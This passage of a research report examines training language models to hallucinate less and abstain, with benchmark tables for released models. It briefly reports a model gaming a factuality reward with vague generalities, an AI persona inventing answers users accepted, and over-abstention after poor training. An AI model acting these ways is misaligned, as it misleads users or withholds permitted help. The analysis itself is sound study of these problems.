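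Even so, not all of those abstentions were mistakes. An answer with a 66% chance of being right is worth giving only if the penalty for an error is less than about 1.9 times the reward for a correct answer. The finding matters more for measurement. Adding an "Unknown" option to the prompt can change the abstention rate without any training, so a before-and-after comparison has to use the same prompt for both models.

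### True and false claims in long answers

A falling hallucination rate in long answers could mean that the model dropped false claims, added true ones or wrote less. Counting true and false claims separately distinguishes these cases. The table gives the average counts per answer for four methods. The last column shows how many true claims would remain after deleting claims at random from the original answers to match each method's total.

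| Method and base model | True claims | False claims | True claims after random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary RAR, Qwen3-8B | 8.8 → 8.6 | 21.2 → 5.0 | 4.0 |
| Meta reward, Llama-3.1-8B | 23.5 → 29.0 | 22.1 → 10.8 | 20.5 |
| Mask-DPO, Llama-3.1-8B | 16.8 → 12.2 | 31.6 → 15.2 | 9.5 |
| DPO on confidence pairs, Llama-2-7B | 12.2 → 11.3 | 5.2 → 2.1 | 9.4 |

(The Meta row covers six sets of prompts and its "false" claims are unsupported ones. The other rows cover biographies. Each study used its own verifier, so only comparisons within a row are safe.)

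All four methods did better than random deletion, so indiscriminate cutting does not explain their gains in general. Binary RAR cut the average biography from 30.0 claims to 13.6, and nearly all of the net loss was false claims. Mask-DPO did less well, losing 4.6 true claims while removing 16.4 false ones. Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on which facts were lost, and a birthplace and a minor award count equally in these totals.

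For the same reason, more true claims do not always make a better answer. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues got their largest gain in detail on the hard version of FACTORY, a set of human-checked prompts, where supported claims rose from 7.8 to 20.2 per answer. Of their six prompt sets, this was also the only one where GPT-4o chose the original model's answers more often than the trained model's, by 52.9% to 47.1%.

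The training method also affects detail. In the Meta experiments, the first stage of supervised fine-tuning raised precision from 45.0% to 55.9% but reduced supported claims from 23.5 to 17.5. Online training with a relevance term then raised the count to 29.0.

### Ten tests of other skills

Training a model to be more truthful might also weaken skills that have nothing to do with facts. Chen, Asai and colleagues ran the widest check of this, giving their Qwen3 models ten tests before and after training. AlpacaEval and ArenaHard measure how often a language model judge prefers the model's replies to ordinary and difficult requests, respectively. IFEval checks whether replies follow precise instructions, such as a length limit. BBH covers reasoning, GSM8K and Minerva cover mathematics and science problems, and HumanEval and MBPP cover programming. The PopQA and GPQA results here are from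 the version in which the model must guess. The VeriScore columns are for the continuous reward.

| Test | 8B: before | 8B: VeriScore | 8B: Binary RAR | 4B: before | 4B: VeriScore | 4B: Binary RAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | 54.7 | 42.2 | 53.9 | 41.7 | 38.4 | 43.0 |
| ArenaHard | 18.7 | 14.9 | 17.9 | 12.6 | 11.7 | 12.5 |
| IFEval | 87.2 | 88.7 | 85.2 | 86.1 | 86.0 | 84.7 |
| PopQA | 20.2 | 19.6 | 20.6 | 16.4 | 15.4 | 16.4 |
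| GPQA | 48.2 | 47.7 | 48.8 | 44.2 | 40.8 | 42.6 |
| BBH | 62.4 | 61.4 | 66.4 | 60.9 | 59.1 | 58.5 |
| GSM8K | 92.8 | 92.2 | 93.4 | 91.1 | 90.8 | 90.7 |
| Minerva | 80.7 | 79.0 | 82.3 | 82.8 | 82.5 | 83.8 |
| HumanEval | 83.5 | 83.4 | 86.1 | 85.5 | 84.5 | 84.6 |
| MBPP | 67.4 | 66.9 | 67.6 | 65.7 | 66.2 | 65.0 |
| Average | 61.6 | 59.6 | 62.2 | 58.7 | 57.5 | 58.2 |

On the larger model, the AlpacaEval score fell by 1.4% of its starting value after training with Binary RAR and by 22.8% with VeriScore. The Binary RAR drop, 0.8 points on 805 requests, could easily be chance, but the VeriScore drop could not. The Binary RAR model also wrote shorter replies, which the judge rated about as highly as before.

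Almost all the damage from VeriScore was in the two chat tests. On the other eight, the larger model's average fell only from 67.8 to 67.4. This fits Chen, Asai and colleagues' explanation that the VeriScore model learned to write vague, safe generalities. Vague writing lowers the scores a judge gives to open-ended replies but doesn't affect arithmetic or code.

### Who had to stop early

Chen, Asai and colleagues stopped training when a checkpoint lost more than 10% on any of ten tests, and they reported results on the same ten tests. A method trained under this rule cannot show a large loss, so the finding that skills survive is partly a result of how the researchers chose when to stop.

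The published scores also suggest that they did not hold every method to the limit. Both Binary RAR models are well inside it, with worst drops of 4.3% and 3.9%. Four of the eight baseline models are outside it:

- the 8B model trained with VeriScore lost 22.8% on AlpacaEval and 20.3% on ArenaHard
- the 4B model with supervised fine-tuning lost 35% on ArenaHard
- the 4B model trained on general quality lost 14% on IFEval
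- the 4B model trained with DPO lost 13% on ArenaHard

The VeriScore run stopped early, after half the usual number of steps, but the reported model had already exceeded the limit. An earlier checkpoint would have kept more of its chat quality but removed fewer hallucinations. Comparing 1.4% with 22.8% therefore means comparing a run that stayed within the limit with one that went far beyond it. VeriScore still did more harm in half the steps, which counts against it in one respect.

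The 4B models allow a fairer comparison because both the VeriScore and Binary RAR runs stayed within 10% on every test. Binary RAR had the lower hallucination rate on long answers (37.7% of claims against 46.9%) and a slightly higher average on the ten tests (58.2 against 57.5). This evidence supports an advantage for Binary RAR, but the gap in usefulness is far smaller than the headline result suggests. The researchers could settle the matter by plotting hallucination against usefulness for every checkpoint of both runs and comparing the runs where usefulness is equal.

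The ten tests leave out some skills altogether, including safety refusals and long conversations.

### What people make of "I don't know"

Language models made nearly all of these judgements of usefulness. The best evidence from people is *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a study of 599 American adults. Each participant read 18 questions with replies that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had written in advance, and rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5. One group saw nine correct and nine false answers. In other groups, two or four refusals replaced some of the answers. These refusals were either bare ("I'm unable to answer that question") or gave a brief reason, such as conflicting information.

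People liked correct answers best, then false answers, then refusals, although they rated the false answers as less accurate than the correct ones. Judging from the averages, correct answers scored roughly 3.8 and false ones 3.0. Refusals without a reason scored about 1.2. Giving a reason raised this to 1.9 when there were two refusals, but only to 1.4 when there were four, and the smaller increase could be due to chance.

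On the scale used earlier, where a correct answer is worth 1 and a bare refusal 0, those ratings make a false answer worth about +0.7. A developer who trained a model on this kind of satisfaction would be rewarding it for hallucinating. Even if the two explained refusals had replaced only false answers, average satisfaction would still have fallen from 3.38 to about 3.26.

The refusals in this study replaced correct and false answers equally, which weakens the study as evidence against abstention training. Half of the remaining answers were false in every group, so participants had no reason to trust the answers of a system that sometimes refused more than those of one that never did, and Nahar and colleagues found that they did not. The participants also did not have to act on anything they read, and a satisfaction score taken straight after reading does not measure the harm of accepting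 a false answer. In an earlier study that Nahar and colleagues cite, an AI persona invented answers to 52% of unanswerable questions, and users accepted the false answer in more than half of those cases.

However, those refusal rates, 11% and 22% (two and four refusals in 18), were lower than those of the Llama model trained with TruthRL, which abstained on 24% of CRAG questions with documents and 45% without. If abstentions annoy users, the score should penalize them too. Suppose an error loses 1 point and an abstention loses c points. With documents, TruthRL's Llama then scores 37.2 − 24.0c and the accuracy-only model scores 20.8 − 0.2c, so TruthRL is ahead only while c is below 0.69. Wei and colleagues tested a penalty of 0.5 and TruthRL still beat their other methods, but its lead over accuracy-only training shrinks from 16 points with no penalty to 4.5.

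Hedging may suit users better than refusing. *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (2024) trained Llama 2 7B, now an old model, to state its confidence in long answers, then had people make forecasts from those answers. The readers' own probabilities became better calibrated, and their forecasts were at least as accurate as those made with strong models trained by other reinforcement learning methods. The study measured whether the answers helped readers, not whether readers liked them. But many of the confidence statements were plain percentages, and people may read vaguer phrases differently. No study seems to have asked people to compare the same model before and after it learned to abstain.

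### Inherent costs and avoidable ones

A model that can't be certain which of its answers are wrong will inevitably lose some correct ones when it withholds answers. If it withholds ten answers that each have a 30% chance of being right, it loses three correct answers and avoids seven errors on average. A model that follows a penalty of p per error withholds an answer only if the odds of its being right are below p, so the ratio of correct answers lost to errors removed should also be below p. TruthRL trains with a penalty of 1, and all its ratios on CRAG are below 0.2. Being better at recognizing its own errors would lower a model's ratio further.

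When a model gives fewer correct answers without making fewer errors, the training is at fault. Jha and colleagues, for example, first fine-tuned Granite-3.3-2B-Instruct to abstain on questions it had got wrong, then applied reinforcement learning with a reward of −0.95 for abstaining, almost as low as the reward for an error. On mathematics problems, the resulting model abstained 5% of the time and got 25.2% right and 69.4% wrong, compared with 46.0% and 54.0% before either stage. The researchers blame the damage in such runs on the first stage, which left "I don't know" as the response to about 60% of questions.

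Too much training can have a similar effect. Wei and colleagues trained Llama with four rounds of DPO on CRAG with documents, using new preference pairs each time. The model answered 57.5% of questions correctly and 29.5% incorrectly after the third round, but 52.9% correctly and 33.9% incorrectly after the fourth.

Vague replies, irrelevant facts and total abstention also come from poor training design, and the studies above avoided most of them with a relevance term, a stronger KL penalty or an early stop. It is harder to avoid dissatisfying users who wanted an answer. Briefly explaining a refusal helps when refusals are rare, and a hedged guess may help more, but an honest model will still sometimes leave a question unanswered when a less honest one would have given a false answer.

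## What released models show

Recently released models hallucinate less than those of early 2025, both on their developers' tests and on independent ones. The training methods covered so far may be part of the reason. But developers also change a model's size, data, reasoning and search tools between releases, and they publish little about how they train their models.

How much a new model appears to improve also depends on which model it is compared with. In 2025, OpenAI's tests pointed to more hallucination in its reasoning model o3 than in some older models, as PC Gamer reported in *ChatGPT's hallucination problem is getting worse according to OpenAI's own tests*. Any successor therefore looks better compared with o3 than with those older models.

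### OpenAI's figures for GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 with a technical document called a system card. Two of its charts, *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)* and *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*, cover the same tests of long answers (LongFact and biographies). Each cell below gives the rate without web search, then with it. Unlike gpt-5-main, the "thinking" models reason at length before answering.

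| Model | LongFact: concepts | LongFact: objects | Biographies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.9% / – | 1.1% / – | 5.6% / – |
| o3 | 5.9% / 4.5% | 7.9% / 5.1% | 24.2% / 5.7% |
| o4-mini | 2.3% / 3.1% | 9.6% / 4.1% | 37.7% / 5.1% |
| gpt-5-main | 0.8% / – | 1.3% / – | 6.9% / – |
| gpt-5-thinking | 1.1% / 0.7% | 1.4% / 0.8% | 3.7% / 1.0% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 0.9% / 0.6% | 1.8% / 0.8% | 3.7% / 1.0% |

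Turning on search cut o3's hallucination rate on biographies by 76%. With search off for both models, gpt-5-thinking's rate was 85% lower than o3's, so the improvement does not depend on search. The same gpt-5-thinking rate was only 34% lower than GPT-4o's, and gpt-5-main did slightly worse than GPT-4o.

These charts don't show how much each model wrote. A third chart, OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, does. In it, 4.5% of gpt-5-thinking's claims were incorrect, compared with 12.7% for o3, and 4.8% of its responses contained a major error, compared with 22.0%. On average, gpt-5-thinking made 7.2 correct claims per response and o3 made 7.7. That works out to about 0.3 incorrect claims per response for gpt-5-thinking and 1.1 for o3.

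The change from GPT-4o to gpt-5-main was less favourable. The share of incorrect claims fell from 12.9% to 9.6%, but the number of correct claims per response also fell, from 6.8 to 5.9. About 2.4 correct claims were lost for each incorrect one removed, compared with 0.6 for gpt-5-thinking. Both did better than deleting claims at random, which would have removed nearly seven correct claims for each incorrect one.

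### The claims for later OpenAI models

In May 2026, OpenAI made GPT-5.5 Instant the default model in ChatGPT. OpenAI reports in its launch post, *GPT‑5.5 Instant* (2026), that the model produced 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on prompts about subjects such as medicine, law and finance. It also made 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims on difficult conversations that users had flagged for factual errors.

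Both figures come from internal tests, and the post gives no rate for either model. A fall from 40% of claims to 19% would fit the first figure, but so would a fall from 2% to 0.95%. The post also leaves unclear whether "fewer claims" means a smaller share or a smaller number. That matters because OpenAI describes the new model's answers as shorter. If answers became a third shorter and the share of false claims stayed the same, there would be a third fewer hallucinated claims. OpenAI says the model is better at deciding when to search the web, but doesn't say whether search was on in these tests. The flagged conversations may also favour the newer model, since users presumably flagged them because an older one had made mistakes.

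OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a rate of 4.2% on an internal hallucination benchmark for the company's September 2026 flagship, down from 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It gives no rates for Claude or Gemini on this benchmark. Each rate is the lowest the model achieved at any level of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model reasons before it answers.

Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of the post and found that both rates changed on launch day. Astra's went from 4.2% to 2% and back, while Sol's went from 12.2% to 9.4% and back. OpenAI explained that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points with the exact version, set-up and run. A few points is as large as Astra's 4.2% rate itself. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, told Forlini that the system card omits even the number of test items.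 With 500 items, for example, chance alone would make 4.2% uncertain by about 1.8 points either way. The drop from 12.2% to 4.2% would still be too large to attribute to chance, but its exact size would be unclear.

OpenAI's claims for GPT-6.1 Terra, a cheaper model released on 26 October 2026, are more informative because they cover two levels of effort. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.1 Terra* reports that the error rate on OpenAI's internal benchmark at low effort fell from 53.6% for GPT-5.6 Terra to 16.7%, and that the new model reached 4.3% at maximum effort. The Geek's *OpenAI выпустила GPT-6.1 Terra* reports that the maximum-effort rate fell by 18 points, which implies 22.3% for the older model.

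| Reasoning effort | GPT-5.6 Terra | GPT-6.1 Terra |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 53.6% | 16.7% |
| Maximum | 22.3% | 4.3% |

Terra at low effort made fewer errors than the old model at maximum effort. Running Terra at low effort saves money, but its error rate is still about four times the best published figure. The test uses prompts that tend to provoke errors, and OpenAI cautions that results may differ in everyday conversations, as InfoCity's *OpenAI выпустила GPT-6.1 Terra* (2026) reports. The old model's 53.6% is therefore not an estimate of how often it misled ordinary users.

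### AA-Omniscience

Independent tests are needed to compare OpenAI's models with other developers'. One is AA-Omniscience, a benchmark from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. According to the paper *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a language model wrote the original version's 6,000 questions from academic and industry sources. The questions cover 42 topics in six domains: business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics.

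The main ranking uses the net score (right minus wrong answers), which ranges from −100 to 100. The benchmark's hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all responses that are not correct, which include wrong answers, partial answers and abstentions.

Version 1.1 of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, launched in October 2026, drops questions that had become too easy. A different model leads each of its three rankings. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68%. Google's Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. Gemini 4 Carbon has the best net score, at 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 at 48 and Fable 5.1 at 46.

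For some models, the missing scores can be calculated from the published ones. If C is the percentage correct and W the percentage wrong, the net score is C − W and the hallucination rate is W/(100 − C). Carbon has a net score of 54 and a hallucination rate of 11%, so it got about 59% right and 5% wrong. The GPT-5.5 row below uses scores from *OpenAI’s latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards* on the original version, so it isn't directly comparable with the other two.

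| Model | Correct | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 11% | 54 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 69% | 46 |
| GPT-5.5 (original version) | 57% | 37% | 86% | 20 |

Fable 5.1 answers more questions correctly than Carbon but guesses much more often when it lacks the answer. It is the better choice only if the penalty for a wrong answer is less than about half the credit for a right one. GPT-5.5 showed the same pattern, with the highest accuracy at its release but the third-highest net score, behind Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview (33) and Claude Opus 4.7 (26).

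The hallucination rate alone can be even more misleading. Artificial Analysis reported that MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate on the benchmark in June 2026, at 1%, compared with 12% for the runner-up. A model can get a rate this low by abstaining on nearly every question it would otherwise get wrong, however little it knows. Argon's low rate also came with limited coverage. Its net score is outside the top three, so its accuracy should be no higher than about 48%.

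The best net score was 33 when GPT-5.5 came out and has since risen to 54 on version 1.1, even though removing the easy questions lowered most models' scores. Memorised questions are unlikely to explain much of the rise. Across 86 models, scores on the public and private questions differed by only 0.2 points on average, with a correlation of 0.991, although an individual model could still be an exception.

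### HalluHard

AA-Omniscience tests short answers from memory, while *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tests conversations in which models have to cite sources. It has 950 opening questions: 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. After each opening question, a second language model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions.

For tasks other than programming, a judge model extracts individual claims and follows their citations. It searches the web in up to five rounds, opens web pages and PDFs, and checks whether the source exists and whether it supports the claim. The claim counts as a hallucination if either check fails. Fan and colleagues give the example of a claim that SimpleQA covers time-sensitive knowledge. The cited paper exists, but it specifies that the answers should not change over time. For programming, the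 score is the share of responses that contain an invented package, import or function call.

| Model | Average | Programming | Legal | Medical | Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-thinking | 64.8% | 41.2% | 46.9% | 83.8% | 87.3% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking | 53.8% | 32.2% | 33.5% | 74.0% | 75.3% |
| … with search | 38.2% | 15.8% | 35.6% | 48.8% | 52.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 61.9% | 31.7% | 46.0% | 85.9% | 84.1% |
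| Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.0% | 25.7% | 44.8% | 85.6% | 84.0% |
| … with search | 30.2% | 29.0% | 33.0% | 29.2% | 29.6% |

GPT-5-thinking has an average hallucination rate of 64.8% on HalluHard, but OpenAI reported only 1.1% for it on LongFact concepts, both without search. HalluHard covers more obscure subjects and uses a much stricter definition, under which a true claim fails if the cited source doesn't support it. Neither number is a general hallucination rate for GPT-5.

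Search halved Opus 4.5's average hallucination rate, but its rate rose slightly on programming, as did GPT-5.2-thinking's on legal cases. Search also reduced faulty references by a larger proportion than unsupported content. On research questions, the share of GPT-5.2-thinking's claims with a faulty reference fell from 28.1% to 6.4%, while the share whose content the source did not support fell from 73.8% to 51.6%. For Opus 4.5, faulty references fell from 38.6% to 7.0% and unsupported content from 83.9% to 29.5%.

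A model can confirm that a paper exists from a search result, because titles appear all over the web, but checking a detail usually requires the full text, since the detail may not appear anywhere else. Many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open from the links they found. Fan and colleagues noticed that Claude cited more encyclopedias and GPT more research papers. This probably explains part of Claude's lead, since Claude may have chosen sources that were easier to read rather than read its sources more carefully.

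Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a first answer reappeared later in the conversation. Hallucination rose over the turns in the three domains that require citations, but fell in programming because the follow-up questions were usually narrower.

The benchmark also has weaknesses. In a check of about 120 claims, the judge agreed with people on 97% of reference decisions but only 88% of content decisions. To limit costs, Fan and colleagues used 100 opening questions in each of the three citation domains and sampled five claims per response. Sampling stops long answers from dominating the average, but a model that makes only a few safe claims will still have a lower hallucination rate, although Fan and colleagues argue that equal samples keep a model from scoring well by saying less.

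### Search, reasoning and size

Some comparisons change only one thing, while others change the whole model.

| Comparison | Hallucination rate | What differs |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, without and with search (HalluHard) | 60.0% → 30.2% | Search |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, low and maximum effort (OpenAI's test) | 53.6% → 22.3% | Reasoning |
| GPT-5-nano and GPT-5 (HalluHard) | 85.1% → 71.8% | Size, and possibly training |
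| GPT-5.6 and GPT-6.1 Terra, low effort (OpenAI's test) | 53.6% → 16.7% | The whole model |
| o3 and gpt-5-thinking, no search (biographies) | 24.2% → 3.7% | The whole model |
| GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.5 Instant (OpenAI's test) | 52.5% fewer false claims | The whole model, and possibly search and length |

Search is the easiest cause to isolate because a tester can switch it off. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* reports that on Google's FACTS benchmark, Gemini 3 Pro scored 76.4% from memory and 83.8% with search, while GPT-5 scored 55.8% and about 77%. Search seems to make up for much of what GPT-5 doesn't know, but the difference between a model's two scores doesn't measure the effect of search, because the two parts use different questions.

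Changing the amount of reasoning affects hallucination in some models more than others. On HalluHard's legal questions, GPT-5.2 hallucinated 46.4% of its claims with reasoning off, 28.8% at low effort, 33.5% at medium and 25.7% at high. Opus 4.5 stayed between 44.7% and 46.2% at every level, while the number of different sources it cited rose from 734 to 1,073. DeepSeek's reasoning and non-reasoning modes had almost the same average hallucination rate. More reasoning often produces longer answers, which contain more claims that could be wrong.

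The effect of size is harder to isolate, because developers rarely train a large and a small model in exactly the same way. Larger versions of GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 did better on HalluHard, but gpt-5-thinking-mini matched the full gpt-5-thinking on biographies. The same problem affects GPT-4.5, a model from early 2025 that is sometimes given as an example of what scale can do. OpenAI claimed a hallucination rate of 37.1%, compared with 61.8% for the previous version, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "a giant, expensive model". But ChannelNews' *Latest Version of ChatGPT Hallucinates Much Less* reports that OpenAI had also trained it on human feedback and new data.

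### How much comes from training to abstain?

The clearest sign that a released model learned to abstain is the earlier comparison of o4-mini and gpt-5-thinking-mini on SimpleQA. Kalai and colleagues report that the newer model abstained on 52% of the questions and o4-mini on 1%. If o4-mini had skipped questions at random until it attempted only 48% of them, it would have answered about 12% of all the questions correctly. The newer model answered 22% correctly, so it was fairly good at choosing which questions to skip. TruthRL produced a similar pattern, but that doesn't show that OpenAI used a similar reward.

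More reasoning can also lead to more abstention. Fan and colleagues asked models 350 short questions about obscure or invented facts, and GPT-5.2-thinking abstained much more than GPT-5.2 without reasoning, especially on obscure facts. DeepSeek's models showed the opposite trend. Comparing effort levels therefore doesn't fully separate better reasoning from greater caution. In the same test, models abstained more readily on invented artworks and papers than on real but little-known ones. Fan and colleagues suggest that traces of the real ones in the training data make a model more likely to guess.

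Developers disclose too little to show which training methods reduced hallucination in their released models. The launch post for GPT-5.5 Instant doesn't describe the training behind its factual gains. The Astra post credits years of work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment, but doesn't identify which of them lowered the hallucination rate. Under OpenAI's Model Spec, its published rules for how its models should behave, expressing uncertainty or asking for clarification is better than giving confident information that may be wrong. This is evidence of what OpenAI is aiming for, but not of how it trains its models to do it.

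A developer could isolate the effect of factuality training by testing two models made from the same pretrained base, one with that training and one without, at the same effort and with search off. Outsiders can make part of this comparison with the published stages of Tülu 3. For closed models, they can at least repeat the forced-guess test that Chen, Asai and colleagues used on Binary RAR. If a newer model beats an older one only when both may abstain, the gain comes from abstaining rather than greater knowledge. Outsiders still could not tell whether the abstaining came from a reward, preference pairs or a system prompt.
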